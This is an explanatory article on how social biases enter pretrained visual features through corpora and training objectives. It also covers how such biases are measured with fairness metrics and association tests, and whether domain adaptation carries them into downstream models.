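# Social bias in pretrained visual features, and whether domain adaptation passes it on

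## Pretrained features, domain adaptation and three meanings of social bias

Domain adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that fit a model to a setting different from the one its labelled training examples came from. In computer vision, the model usually starts from a pretrained backbone, a neural network trained on a very large image collection (the pretraining corpus) that turns any picture into a list of numbers. Those numbers can carry social biases concerning gender, race, age, income or geography, and a system built on them may or may not end up biased in the same way. Adaptation can weaken, preserve or strengthen a bias. It often uses no labels from the new setting, so nobody can directly count the model's errors there.

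### What a backbone produces

The list of numbers is called a feature vector. The largest Meta backbone described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) summarises an image in 4,096 numbers. A single number need not mean anything a person could name, but the geometry of the vectors matters, because pictures that the network treats as alike get vectors pointing in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. To recognise objects, a developer can add one simple layer that multiplies each number by a weight for each object, adds up the products for each object and picks the object with the highest total.

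The oldest common way to pretrain a backbone uses labels. People sort pictures into categories, the network learns to predict the category, and developers discard the network's last layer and keep the rest. ImageNet, the standard collection for this, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories.

Self-supervised training uses no category labels and builds its task from the images alone. In DINOv3, the training program cuts two large and eight small crops from each picture. One copy of the network, the student, is trained to give the same output for a small crop as a second copy, the teacher, gives for a large crop of the same picture. The student is also trained to reconstruct the teacher's features for patches of the image that are hidden from it. Siméoni and colleagues drew the main part of their corpus, 1.689 billion images, from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram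 pictures.

Captions offer a third kind of supervision. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step computes a similarity score between every image and every text in a batch of N pairs. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. Because CLIP maps images and text into the same space, a user can classify a picture by comparing it with written category names, without labelled examples.

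The training task shapes the features even when the images stay the same. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. With a single layer trained on top, the two scored almost the same on ImageNet (65.8 and 66.4 percent), but CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7 percent against 54.1). CLIP's features tracked object type and visible text more closely, while DINO's tracked colour and style. Two backbones trained on the same images may therefore also differ in their biases, though Liu and colleagues did not test that. Label-trained, self-supervised and caption-trained backbones all remain in use, and *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) includes all three types among the 36 pretrained backbones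 it studies.

### A chain of three datasets

Suppose a developer wants to recognise household objects, such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes, in Asian homes. The backbone's pretraining corpus might be a billion web pictures that the developer has never looked at. The developer also has a few thousand labelled photographs from North American homes, which are the source domain. Unlabelled photographs from Asian homes are the target domain.

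Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues built almost exactly this test in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022). Their source domain has 2,930 images from North America and Europe, their target domain has 8,813 from Asia, Africa and South America, and the task covers 58 object categories.

A claim that bias came from the "source" refers to different data in the two papers. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) call the pretraining corpus the source dataset, the backbone the source model, and the labelled images for the new task the target dataset. Prabhu and colleagues use "source" for the labelled household photographs.

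The developer can use the backbone in several ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the backbone and train only a new last layer. Any bias in the features remains available to that layer, which may or may not use it. Full fine-tuning trains every layer, so the features can change too. Both methods learn only from labelled images.

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses the labelled source images together with the unlabelled target images. Some methods train the features to have the same distribution in both domains (feature alignment), and others treat the model's own predictions on target images as if they were true labels (pseudo-labels). Nguyen (2025) notes in *VirDA* that existing pipelines generally fine-tune the backbone again for each pair of source and target. The backbone therefore changes much as it does in full fine-tuning, but all the human-checked labels still come from North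 America.

Two reference models help to judge the result. A source-only model learns from the source domain and is applied to the target domain without adaptation. A target-supervised model learns from labelled target images and indicates the score adaptation might reach. In the household test, the source-only model scored 54.7 percent and the target-supervised model 67.7 percent, averaged over categories. The best of four adaptation methods scored 58.7 percent, closing a little under a third of the gap. These averages do not show which households gained.

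Developers also choose the backbone, usually for accuracy. *PAS* (2026) proposes a method for choosing one before adaptation, based on its expected accuracy on the target domain, and acknowledges that the method will probably select a biased backbone if it scores higher.

### How the target domain can differ

In this section, x is an image, y is its label and a is the sensitive attribute, the social category across which someone compares the model, such as household income. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100,000 face images, defines each type of shift by the probability distribution that changes between source and target.

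- Image appearance, P(x). Kitchens look different. Prabhu and colleagues single out two forms of this. In context shift the surroundings of an object change: toothbrushes in their source domain mostly appear in bathrooms, and in the target domain in far more varied places. In subpopulation shift the mix of varieties inside a category changes: brooms make up much more of "cleaning equipment" in the target domain.
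- Label frequencies, P(y). The target domain may simply contain more stoves and fewer toothbrushes.
- Group shares, P(a). Lower-income homes may be a tenth of the source photographs and half of the target ones. *Change is Hard* (2023) treats as a case of its own the attribute that is missing from the training data altogether.
- The correlation between group and label, P(y, a). Motorcycles might come mostly from wealthy households in the source domain and from households at every income in the target domain.

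The last definition covers more than its name suggests, because the joint distribution P(y, a) also changes whenever label frequencies or group shares change. Isolating a change in the correlation requires holding both fixed and checking whether P(y | a), the frequency of a label within a group, has changed. Real pairs of domains usually combine several of these shifts.

### Three meanings of social bias

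A stereotyped association is a property of the features alone, before the backbone is used for any task. If pictures of women lay closer to pictures of kitchens than comparable pictures of men did, the features would contain a stereotype even if it never caused a later system to make a mistake. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that researchers have documented many social biases in CLIP's features, and association tests exist to measure them.

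A spurious correlation is a link between a sensitive attribute and a label that helps prediction on the training data but may not hold elsewhere. CelebA, a widely used dataset of celebrity faces, has a disproportionate number of older men and younger women. Salman and colleagues trained a model on a subset that exaggerates this pattern, and it tended to predict "old" for men and "young" for women. A model that recognises household objects could make a similar error by using signs of wealth in a room as evidence of a motorcycle.

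The remaining meaning is worse performance for an underrepresented group, which requires no link between group and label. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) give the example of models that recognise soap more readily in a pump bottle than as a bar. A model trained on few images of bar soap will do badly in homes that use it, even if soap is equally common everywhere.

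Household photographs show this kind of gap clearly. The usual test, as *DINOv2* (2023) describes it, has 16,073 images from 289 households in 54 countries and covers 94 concepts. DINOv3 gets 69.6 percent right in the low-income group and 90.9 in the high-income group. By region, it scores 76.7 for Africa, 83.0 for Asia and 90.7 for Europe. The earlier DINOv2 scored 67.4 and 90.5 on the two income groups, so the gap narrowed by about two points. *STAMP* (2026) compared many models on a smaller set of 1,600 images and found the opposite tendency. Better models improved for every income group but gained more on higher-income homes, so it would be unwise to count on general progress to close the gap.

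In practice, one of these kinds of bias can occur without another. Features can encode a stereotype that the last layer does not use, and a recogniser can fail on bar soap without encoding any stereotype about the people who use it. Wang and Russakovsky study spurious correlation and underrepresentation but not stereotyped representations, which they expect to transfer differently, so their results are not evidence about stereotypes.

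### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose the recogniser has to decide whether a photograph shows soap, and a tester runs it on 400 photographs from each of two income groups. The counts are invented.

| | Lower-income homes | Higher-income homes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with soap | 200 | 150 |
| … that the model labels "soap" | 120 | 135 |
| Photographs without soap | 200 | 250 |
| … that the model labels "soap" | 40 | 25 |
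| True positive rate | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Share of all photographs labelled "soap" | 40% | 40% |

The true positive rate is the share of soap photographs that the model finds. It is 60% in one group (120 of 200) and 90% in the other (135 of 150). This 30-point gap violates equal opportunity, which requires the same rate in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had in mind outcomes that people want, such as a loan, where those who would repay should have the same chance of getting one in either group.

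The false positive rate is the share of photographs without soap that the model labels "soap". In this example it is 20% (40 of 200) for one group and 10% (25 of 250) for the other, a gap of 10 points. Wang and Russakovsky measure spurious correlation by the gap in false positive rates between women and men. A classifier that relies on gender to detect blond hair will label non-blond women as blond more often than non-blond men. The gap depends on the score the model needs to answer yes, so Wang and Russakovsky set that threshold for each label to make the share of positive answers match the true share. Hardt and colleagues say that a model satisfies equalized odds when its true positive rates and false positive rates are both equal across groups.

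Demographic parity requires only that the model give the positive answer equally often in each group. The recogniser meets this requirement exactly, labelling 40 percent of each group's photographs as soap, even though it misses 80 soap photographs from poorer homes and 15 from richer ones. Hardt and colleagues object to parity because equal rates can hide very different treatment. They add that it can rule out a perfect model. A flawless soap detector would violate parity because it would label 50 percent of the lower-income photographs as soap and 37.5 percent of the others.

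The measures also respond differently to a shift. Let π be the share of a group's photographs that really show soap. The share the model labels "soap" is then

π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate).

If π in lower-income homes falls from 50 to 25 percent while soap and everything else there look the same as before, the model labels 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 percent of those photographs "soap". Parity now fails by 10 points, though neither error rate has changed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove more generally that when only the label frequencies within groups change, a fixed classifier's gaps in true and false positive rates stay exactly the same, but its parity gap can change.

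A change in group shares can alter overall accuracy without altering accuracy within either group. With the table's counts, the model is right on 70 percent of lower-income photographs and 90 percent of the others, or 80 percent overall. If three quarters of the photographs in the target domain came from lower-income homes, overall accuracy would drop to 75 percent. Adaptation usually changes the classifier as well, and the target images look different, so error-rate gaps are no longer guaranteed to carry over. Someone has to measure them again in the target domain, which requires labels.

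### Whether a gap remains, and where it came from

Suppose that, after adaptation to Asian homes, the recogniser's true positive rate is still 30 points lower in poorer households. The group gap has survived adaptation, but the backbone may not have caused it. The source domain may contain few photographs of poor homes, the labels for those photographs may be worse, or the photographs may be darker and harder for any model. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, argue more generally that opposing causal accounts can be constructed to fit any dataset equally well, so the data alone cannot identify the cause. A cause may also explain only part of a gap. In the experiment on household photographs in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), ImageNet's thin coverage of much of the world is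 a plausible reason why some income groups are harder for the model, but it cannot explain why training amplifies that difference.

Finding the cause of the gap requires repeating the adaptation on the same images with a control backbone that has less of the suspected bias, or none. If the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, the 20-point reduction measures bias transfer, meaning bias in the finished model that is there because the backbone had it. If the gap stays at 30, the suspected bias in the backbone isn't causing it. Salman and colleagues, and Wang and Russakovsky, compare backbones this way, but they retrain them on labelled images. Prabhu and colleagues adapt without target labels, but they don't use a control backbone.

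## How social bias gets from a training corpus into visual features

A control backbone can show that a bias came from pretraining, but not how pretraining introduced it. A pretraining corpus may contain few pictures of some groups of people, show others mostly in certain settings, or pair them with loaded words. The training task then affects which of these patterns the features encode.

### Who is in the corpus

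Web corpora don't come with labels for the people in them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added such labels to LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images and their alt-text, the text a web page supplies to describe an image. Several open versions of CLIP were trained on this collection. LAION distributes links to the images, and some no longer worked, so the team used the 375.7 million image-text pairs it could still download in September 2022.

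An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The team kept the 199.9 million whose sides were all at least 30 pixels long, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. Three multimodal language models then labeled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 of these, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The team built a classifier for seven categories of race or ethnicity in much the same way, finding candidate images by searching captions for related countries and terms.

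Two people checked 648 of the images. The classifier never confused male with female, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the humans answered "unclear". Race was harder to label, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) averaging 0.638 between the classifier and the humans and only 0.654 between the two humans. The labels therefore record how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

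About 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. About 28 percent show people who look White, roughly four times the share for the next largest group, people who look Black. More than half show no clear sign of race.

Filtering can widen such gaps before training begins. Corpus builders often use an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its text, and discard the pairs with low scores. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the raw material for another public corpus, and kept the top 30 percent. In a sample of about 11,000 images that each had one detected face, commercial face-analysis software counted 42.1 percent more men than women before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards. Grouping the faces by CLIP's own features gave a smaller rise, from about 26 to 39 percent.

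The filter also discarded more pictures of older women than of older men, and more pairs whose text mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people. The cause may be indirect, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, since pictures of some groups may come from websites with poorer alt-text, but the effect on the corpus is the same. They warn that filtering out a group may make the resulting model worse at recognising that group. Any bias in the old CLIP model's scores also affects which data the next model learns from.

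### What images and captions put together

Even with as many women as men, a corpus that showed the women mostly in kitchens could teach a network that link.

Girrbach and colleagues looked for such links by having a model describe each person from the picture. They then searched the descriptions for topics that turn up with a group more often than chance would predict. Their measure is pointwise mutual information,

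log [ P(group, topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)) ],

which is zero when group and topic are independent. Firearms and the military scored high for Middle Eastern men, and markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women. Among the top topics for White women were pregnancy and flowers, which point to no particular region. The describing model may have added associations of its own, so these results are less direct than a count of the original captions.

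The original alt-text is more worrying. Girrbach and colleagues collected all images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with those in the whole corpus. The share of men was 57 percent higher than expected. The share of people who look Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher, about three times the expected figure, and the share who look Black was 51 percent higher. The shares who look White and East Asian were each 22 percent lower. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33 percent were negative for pictures of men, compared with 21 percent for women and 40 percent for people who look Middle Eastern.

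A caption can have this effect even when it is not about the person in the picture. Alt-text describes a whole image, and only 17 percent of the images with people show both men and women. In the others, whatever the caption mentions becomes linked to a single gender.

Category labels can carry judgements too. The larger version of ImageNet once included slurs and stereotypes among its category names, and its curators later removed the categories for people (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021, *PASS*).

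### How a caption moves an image's features

CLIP's training task turns these pairings into geometry. For a batch of N pairs, let u_i be the feature vector of image i and v_j that of text j, both scaled to length 1. Their product u_i · v_j is then their cosine similarity. In the notation of *DiffCLIP* (2025), a later variant of CLIP, the score of a pairing is

s_ij = (u_i · v_j) / τ,

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. Radford and colleagues let the network learn τ, starting from 0.07, and used batches of 32,768 pairs. The loss has one part that picks the right text for each image and another that picks the right image for each text:

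L(image to text) = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

L(text to image) = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ]

L(CLIP) = ½ [ L(image to text) + L(text to image) ]

Write p_ij for exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), the probability the model gives to text j as the caption of image i. Differentiating image i's term in the first part shows that training pushes its vector in the direction

(1/τ) × ( v_i − Σ_j p_ij v_j ).

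The image's embedding moves towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions, most strongly from those that the model currently scores as likely matches. The pull also depends on the rest of the batch, as *CLIPTTA* (2025) points out in its analysis of this loss. When many images share a caption, each is pulled towards it less strongly.

Suppose a web page shows a female doctor in a white coat and calls her a nurse. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The batch also contains the captions "a doctor" and "a bicycle". Her picture currently has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a nurse", 0.30 with "a doctor" and 0.10 with "a bicycle". With τ at 0.07, the model gives the three captions probabilities of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03. The push is then proportional to

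0.58 v(nurse) − 0.55 v(doctor) − 0.03 v(bicycle).

Her picture moves towards "nurse" and almost as strongly away from "doctor". The bicycle hardly matters.

The update changes weights that the network uses for every image, so similar pictures move as well. Suppose 80 percent of the pictures of women in white coats have the caption "a nurse", against 40 percent of those of men, and training compares each picture with one "nurse" text and one "doctor" text. Let q be the share of "nurse" captions in a set of similar-looking pictures and p the probability the model gives to "nurse". The average push on the set is

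(1/τ) × (q − p) × ( v(nurse) − v(doctor) ),

and it stops when p equals q. At that point the similarity to "nurse" exceeds the similarity to "doctor" by τ × ln(q / (1 − q)). This comes to 0.097 for the women and −0.028 for the men. The women's pictures now lie closer to "nurse" and the men's closer to "doctor", although the coats are the same and no caption mentions gender. To get there, the network has to tell the women's pictures from the men's, so the loss rewards it for encoding gender.

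### How much the captions explain

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether real CLIP models follow their captions in this way. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the LAION images whose captions contain it, kept those showing only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how much closer the word's text vector is to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

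The two measures correlated at between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures represented women and men. A straight line accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation between words, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The paper therefore states that the data linearly predict 60 to 70 percent of gender bias in CLIP. This figure describes how well caption counts predict which words lean female and by how much. Only retraining CLIP on balanced data would show whether balancing the captions removes that much of the bias.

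Curved fits raised the share by only one to three points. Some of the rest may come from indirect links, where a word seldom appears with pictures of women but often appears alongside words that do appear with them. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who are not White.

Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, found that the choice of corpus predicted a CLIP model's bias better than any other upstream factor they examined, while architecture made little difference. Models trained on corpora that were filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to be more biased.

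### Biases learned without captions

Self-supervised backbones are trained without captions, so word counts cannot explain their biases. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) compared 11 of these models in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models*. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, but their training tasks differed. The team ran 39 association tests, each of which checks whether pictures of one group are closer in a model's feature space to, for example, pictures of pleasant things than pictures of another group are.

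Some of the networks had learned through a contrastive task, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of a picture and usually pushes apart the features of different pictures. Others had learned to predict how far a picture had been rotated or how its pieces fit together, or to sort pictures into clusters. In the final layer, the contrastive models showed between 8 and 12 biased associations at a significance threshold of 0.01, while the rotation model showed none and one of the clustering models showed two.

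Higher accuracy does not explain the difference in bias counts. A model trained to predict the relative position of image patches was among the least accurate but had one of the highest counts. BYOL and MoCo, two contrastive models, had more biases than a more accurate network trained with labels. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss strengthens chance resemblances between pictures of a group and pictures of an attribute, but they did not test this. They also had only one network per method, and the networks differed in batch size and length of training, so the training task may not be the whole cause.

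In their layer-by-layer results, the combined strength of the associations was high in the first block of the network, lowest around the third and fourth, and higher again in the fifth. But a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, also showed many apparent biases. To find out why, the team retested 13 of these after shuffling the pixels in the pictures of the groups, which destroys every shape but keeps the pixel values. Eleven remained. The pictures of pleasant things were brighter than those of unpleasant things, just as pictures of light skin are brighter than pictures of dark skin. Most of what the tests detect in early layers may therefore be brightness. The increase in the deep layers, which differs from model to model, is better evidence of learned associations.

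### Opposite biases from the same images

In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) found that networks trained on the same images can differ in the direction of their bias, which suggests that features don't simply copy bias from the images. They ran 15 association tests on six self-supervised transformers, networks that treat an image as a sequence of patches. A score of zero means no association, and the sign gives the direction.

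DINO placed pictures of European Americans closer to pleasant images than it placed pictures of Native Americans (+0.84). MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture, did the reverse (−1.15). The paper's text describes MAE and MoCo as having opposite biases, but its scores for both are negative. MoCo also learned from a smaller version of ImageNet.

On other tests, all six models linked women more with family and men more with careers, with scores from 0.14 to 1.41, and placed Arab-Muslims closer than other people to unpleasant images. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute these shared associations to the data.

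They also used an image generator to make 159,393 edited ImageNet pictures with the gender of the people swapped, then trained three models on them for one extra pass. The gender score of BEiT, another model that learns by filling in hidden patches, fell from 0.65 to 0.45. MoCo's barely changed, from 1.41 to 1.39, and MAE's rose from 0.59 to 0.64. When they trained from scratch on the original and edited pictures together, MoCo's score fell from 1.25 to 1.04, while MAE's again rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55.

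Model size also seems to matter, though less regularly than the paper suggests. The average absolute score over the 15 tests falls from 0.78 in the smallest version of iGPT, which is trained to predict pixels, to 0.53 in the largest. For MAE, the average rises from 0.74 to 0.76 and then falls to 0.63 as model size increases.

The corpus supplies regularities, and the training task influences which of them the features keep and even the direction of an association, so bias in features is not a copy of bias in the data. This is compatible with the LAION result, because CLIP's loss directly rewards reproducing which words go with which pictures, so word counts should predict much of its bias. DINO and MAE have no such target. Some of the disagreement between them may also come from the tests, which use between 3 and 55 pictures per concept. Two networks that respond differently to brightness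 could get opposite scores without having learned opposite things about people.

The two studies of self-supervised models also don't yield a simple ranking of training tasks. Contrastive models were the most biased among the ResNets. Among the transformers, the group trained to compare altered copies of a picture, which includes MoCo, showed fewer biases than the group trained to reconstruct or predict pixels or patches. Sirotkin and colleagues tested no models from the reconstruction and prediction group. The results on depth also differ, since bias grew towards the end of the contrastive ResNets but declined in the later layers of the comparable transformers.

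### Pretraining without people

If harmful associations come from pictures of people, a developer could leave those pictures out. Asano and colleagues built the PASS dataset to do this and to avoid using people's photographs without consent. They started from 100 million Flickr photographs, kept the 17 million with a permissive licence and removed damaged files. They then used automatic face and body detectors to cut the set to about six million. Finally, they limited each photographer to 80 pictures and had human annotators check a sample of the remainder, which left 1.44 million images.

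The loss in quality was small for most uses. The team used the same contrastive method, MoCo-v2, to pretrain one model on PASS and another on ImageNet. With the features held fixed, the PASS model was better at recognising scenes (52.8 percent against 50.1) and worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of common objects (81.0 against 91.6). After fine-tuning, both models detected people with an average precision of 55.5. To isolate the effect of removing people, the team also built a version of PASS without the people filter, in which 57 percent of the images contain humans. Most results for the two versions were within two points of each other.

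A backbone trained on PASS cannot have learned from its corpus to associate women with kitchens, because PASS contains no images of women. It can still have learned from images of people's homes, streets and possessions, and the photographs with known locations come mainly from Western countries and Japan. Asano and colleagues warn against treating PASS as free of bias. They did not test for social bias, so their work does not show how much training on PASS reduces it.

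A backbone pretrained on PASS, which has no pictures of people, still produces features for faces. The network with random weights had not been trained on pictures of people either, and it failed many association tests because of brightness. Any later training on pictures of people can also add new associations. A PASS backbone is therefore more useful as a control for finding out what pictures of people contribute during pretraining than as a guarantee of fair features.

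### Looking for the bias inside CLIP

A backbone's bias might be concentrated in a few components that a developer could switch off. In a vision transformer, the natural candidates are attention heads, small units that each gather information from across the image and add a vector to a running total. CLIP's image features are a sum of such contributions, so researchers can replace one head's vector with its average over all images and see which predictions change.

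Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for bias in individual heads of a CLIP model with 384 attention heads. The model classified the people in 25,416 photographs into 42 occupations. To find heads that might carry bias, the team compared each head's output with text vectors for gender, age and occupation. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted occupation is unrelated to the person's group and 1 when the relation is as strong as possible.

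Neutralising four heads lowered V for gender from 0.381 to 0.362, so about 95 percent of the measured bias remained. Accuracy rose from 64.3 to 64.7 percent. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads. The team had used V on the same photographs to set the thresholds for choosing heads, which may overstate the reduction.

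The effect was much larger for some occupations. Before the four heads were removed, the model misclassified 78.2 percent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 percent of male doctors. Removing the heads lowered the figure for women to 55.3 percent, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement. But the model also became 5.4 points worse at recognising nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to diagnose bias and do not recommend it for correcting bias.

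They describe their search for such components in an image encoder as new, but Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, had already located gender-related heads in CLIP and reported larger effects. On synthetic pictures of workers, Yeo and colleagues cut the accuracy gap between women and men in the ten most biased occupations from 54.7 to 18.0 points for a model of the same type. Their method also strengthens the heads that carry occupation information, so switching heads off does not explain the whole drop. When they only switched heads off and tested the model on real faces, a measure of gender skew in searches for words such as "evil" and "smart" fell from 30.1 to 26.2.

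Age was harder to locate. Neutralising the three heads that Yasser and colleagues had picked out for age lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3 percent of young guards and 44.8 percent of older ones before the change, and it still recognised 44.8 percent of older guards afterwards. The test included only 29 older guards. Yasser and colleagues leave open whether CLIP spreads information about age over many heads or their method picked the wrong ones.

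## Tests for social bias in a frozen feature extractor

Developers can test a downloaded backbone for social bias before deciding what to use it for. Some tests compare the feature vectors with one another. Others add a classifier or a text prompt and measure bias in the output, which includes any bias from the added part.

### The image embedding association test

Sirotkin et al. and Brinkmann et al. both measured bias with the image embedding association test (iEAT). Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted it from a psychological test that times people as they sort words and pictures into categories. Someone who links men with careers tends to sort faster when men and careers go in the same category. A network has no reaction time to measure, so iEAT uses the cosine similarity between image embeddings.

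The tester supplies pictures of two groups, X and Y (say, men and women), and of two attributes, A and B (say, careers and family life). The backbone turns every picture into a vector. For each picture w of a person, the tester computes

s(w) = (mean cosine similarity to A) − (mean cosine similarity to B),

and then the effect size

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

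Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Picture | Mean similarity to career pictures | Mean similarity to family pictures | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Man 2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Man 3 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Woman 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Woman 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Woman 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The men average 0.05 and the women −0.03. The standard deviation of all six values is 0.059, so d = 0.08 / 0.059 = 1.35. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

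A permutation test then checks whether chance could produce such a difference. The tester splits the six pictures into two sets of three in all 20 possible ways. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger difference than the real one. Only the split that swaps Man 3 with Woman 1 has a larger difference, so p = 1/20 = 0.05.

The effect size d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, and it can never exceed 2, however far apart they are. Dividing every s in the table by 100 would leave d at 1.35, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. So d can be large even when the difference in similarity is too small to change any classification. It can also be positive when both groups lie closer to family pictures than to career pictures, as long as the women lie closer still.

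Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests on two self-supervised networks from 2020, iGPT and the contrastive model SimCLRv2, both pretrained on ImageNet. At a threshold of p < 0.1, iGPT showed eight significant associations and SimCLRv2 showed five. The table gives effect sizes for some of the tests, with an asterisk marking results that were not significant.

| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
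| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant (a harmless check) | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Arab-Muslims with unpleasant, other people with pleasant | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Light skin with pleasant, dark skin with unpleasant | 1.26 | −0.19* |
| Thin people with pleasant, fat people with unpleasant | 1.67 | −0.30* |

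A threshold of 0.1 is lenient. When Steed and Caliskan divided the flower and insect pictures at random 1,000 times, 10.3 percent of the divisions passed it. About three of the 30 results would therefore be positive by chance, compared with the 13 they found. A negative result is weak evidence too, because several tests use very few pictures, such as the disability test, which has four per group.

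The results also depend on the layer tested. The features above come from the middle of iGPT, where features work best for recognising objects. The features that iGPT uses to predict the next pixel showed very little significant bias. Yet when Steed and Caliskan had the model complete cropped portraits of artificial faces, 52.5 percent of the completions for women's faces had a bikini or low-cut top, while 42.5 percent of those for men's faces had a suit or other work clothes. They used only five faces of each gender, with eight completions per face, but a layer can evidently show little bias on iEAT even when the model's output is stereotyped.

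Small changes to a network can also reverse the sign of a score. Brinkmann and colleagues compared two versions of DINO that divide the image into patches of different sizes. The score for linking Asian Americans with "foreign" was 0.32 with 8-pixel patches and −0.86 with 16-pixel patches. That test has six pictures per group, so neither score is strong evidence of how the backbone represents Asian Americans in general.

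### Meta's three fairness indicators

*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues at Meta, 2022) proposed a broader set of tests that use existing datasets and apply to any backbone. It compared four versions of one large convolutional network. One had learned from ImageNet labels and one from the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, a weak form of supervision. The other two were self-supervised, one on ImageNet and one on a billion unfiltered Instagram pictures.

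**Harmful labels.** A classifier assigns object labels to pictures of people. For each group, the tester counts the pictures whose five most likely labels include a harmful one with a confidence of at least 0.1. Harmful labels include the names of apes, pigs and snakes, and the only crime-related label, "prison". A classifier whose confidence never reaches 0.1 would score zero, so the tester also counts correct labels such as "face".

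The backbones ranked differently on different sets of pictures. On about 3,000 face crops from Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid participants in the United States, the self-supervised models gave the fewest harmful labels. The label-trained and hashtag-trained models gave more, and differed more between groups. On 43,523 people cropped from everyday photographs in Open Images, self-supervised training on ImageNet still did best, but label-trained ImageNet came next and both Instagram models did worse, mainly because they produced more animal names. These harmful-label results on Open Images conflict with Goyal and colleagues' overall conclusion that self-supervised training on unfiltered internet pictures leads to fewer errors than training on ImageNet labels.

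**Objects in homes around the world.** This indicator uses Dollar Street, a set of household photographs that the DINOv2 and DINOv3 developers also used. A prediction counts as a hit if the right object is among the top five. Each household contributes 53 pictures on average, and they tend to look alike, so the tester averages the results within each household before averaging across households.

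Hit rates differed by about 25 points between low-income and high-income homes and by about 20 between Africa and Europe. These gaps overlap, since 37 of the 62 low-income households are in Africa and none is in Europe. The self-supervised Instagram model had the highest hit rate in every group, and its relative improvement over the label-trained model was generally largest in the groups with the lowest hit rates. However, a group can have the larger relative improvement and still fall further behind. If one group rises from 40 to 50 percent and another from 80 to 92, the first has the larger relative gain (25 percent against 15), but the gap grows from 40 points to 42.

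Both indicators need a classifier, which self-supervised backbones lack, so Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned such models on part of ImageNet to add one. They acknowledge that ImageNet may itself introduce bias, so the scores reflect both the backbone and how it was adapted.

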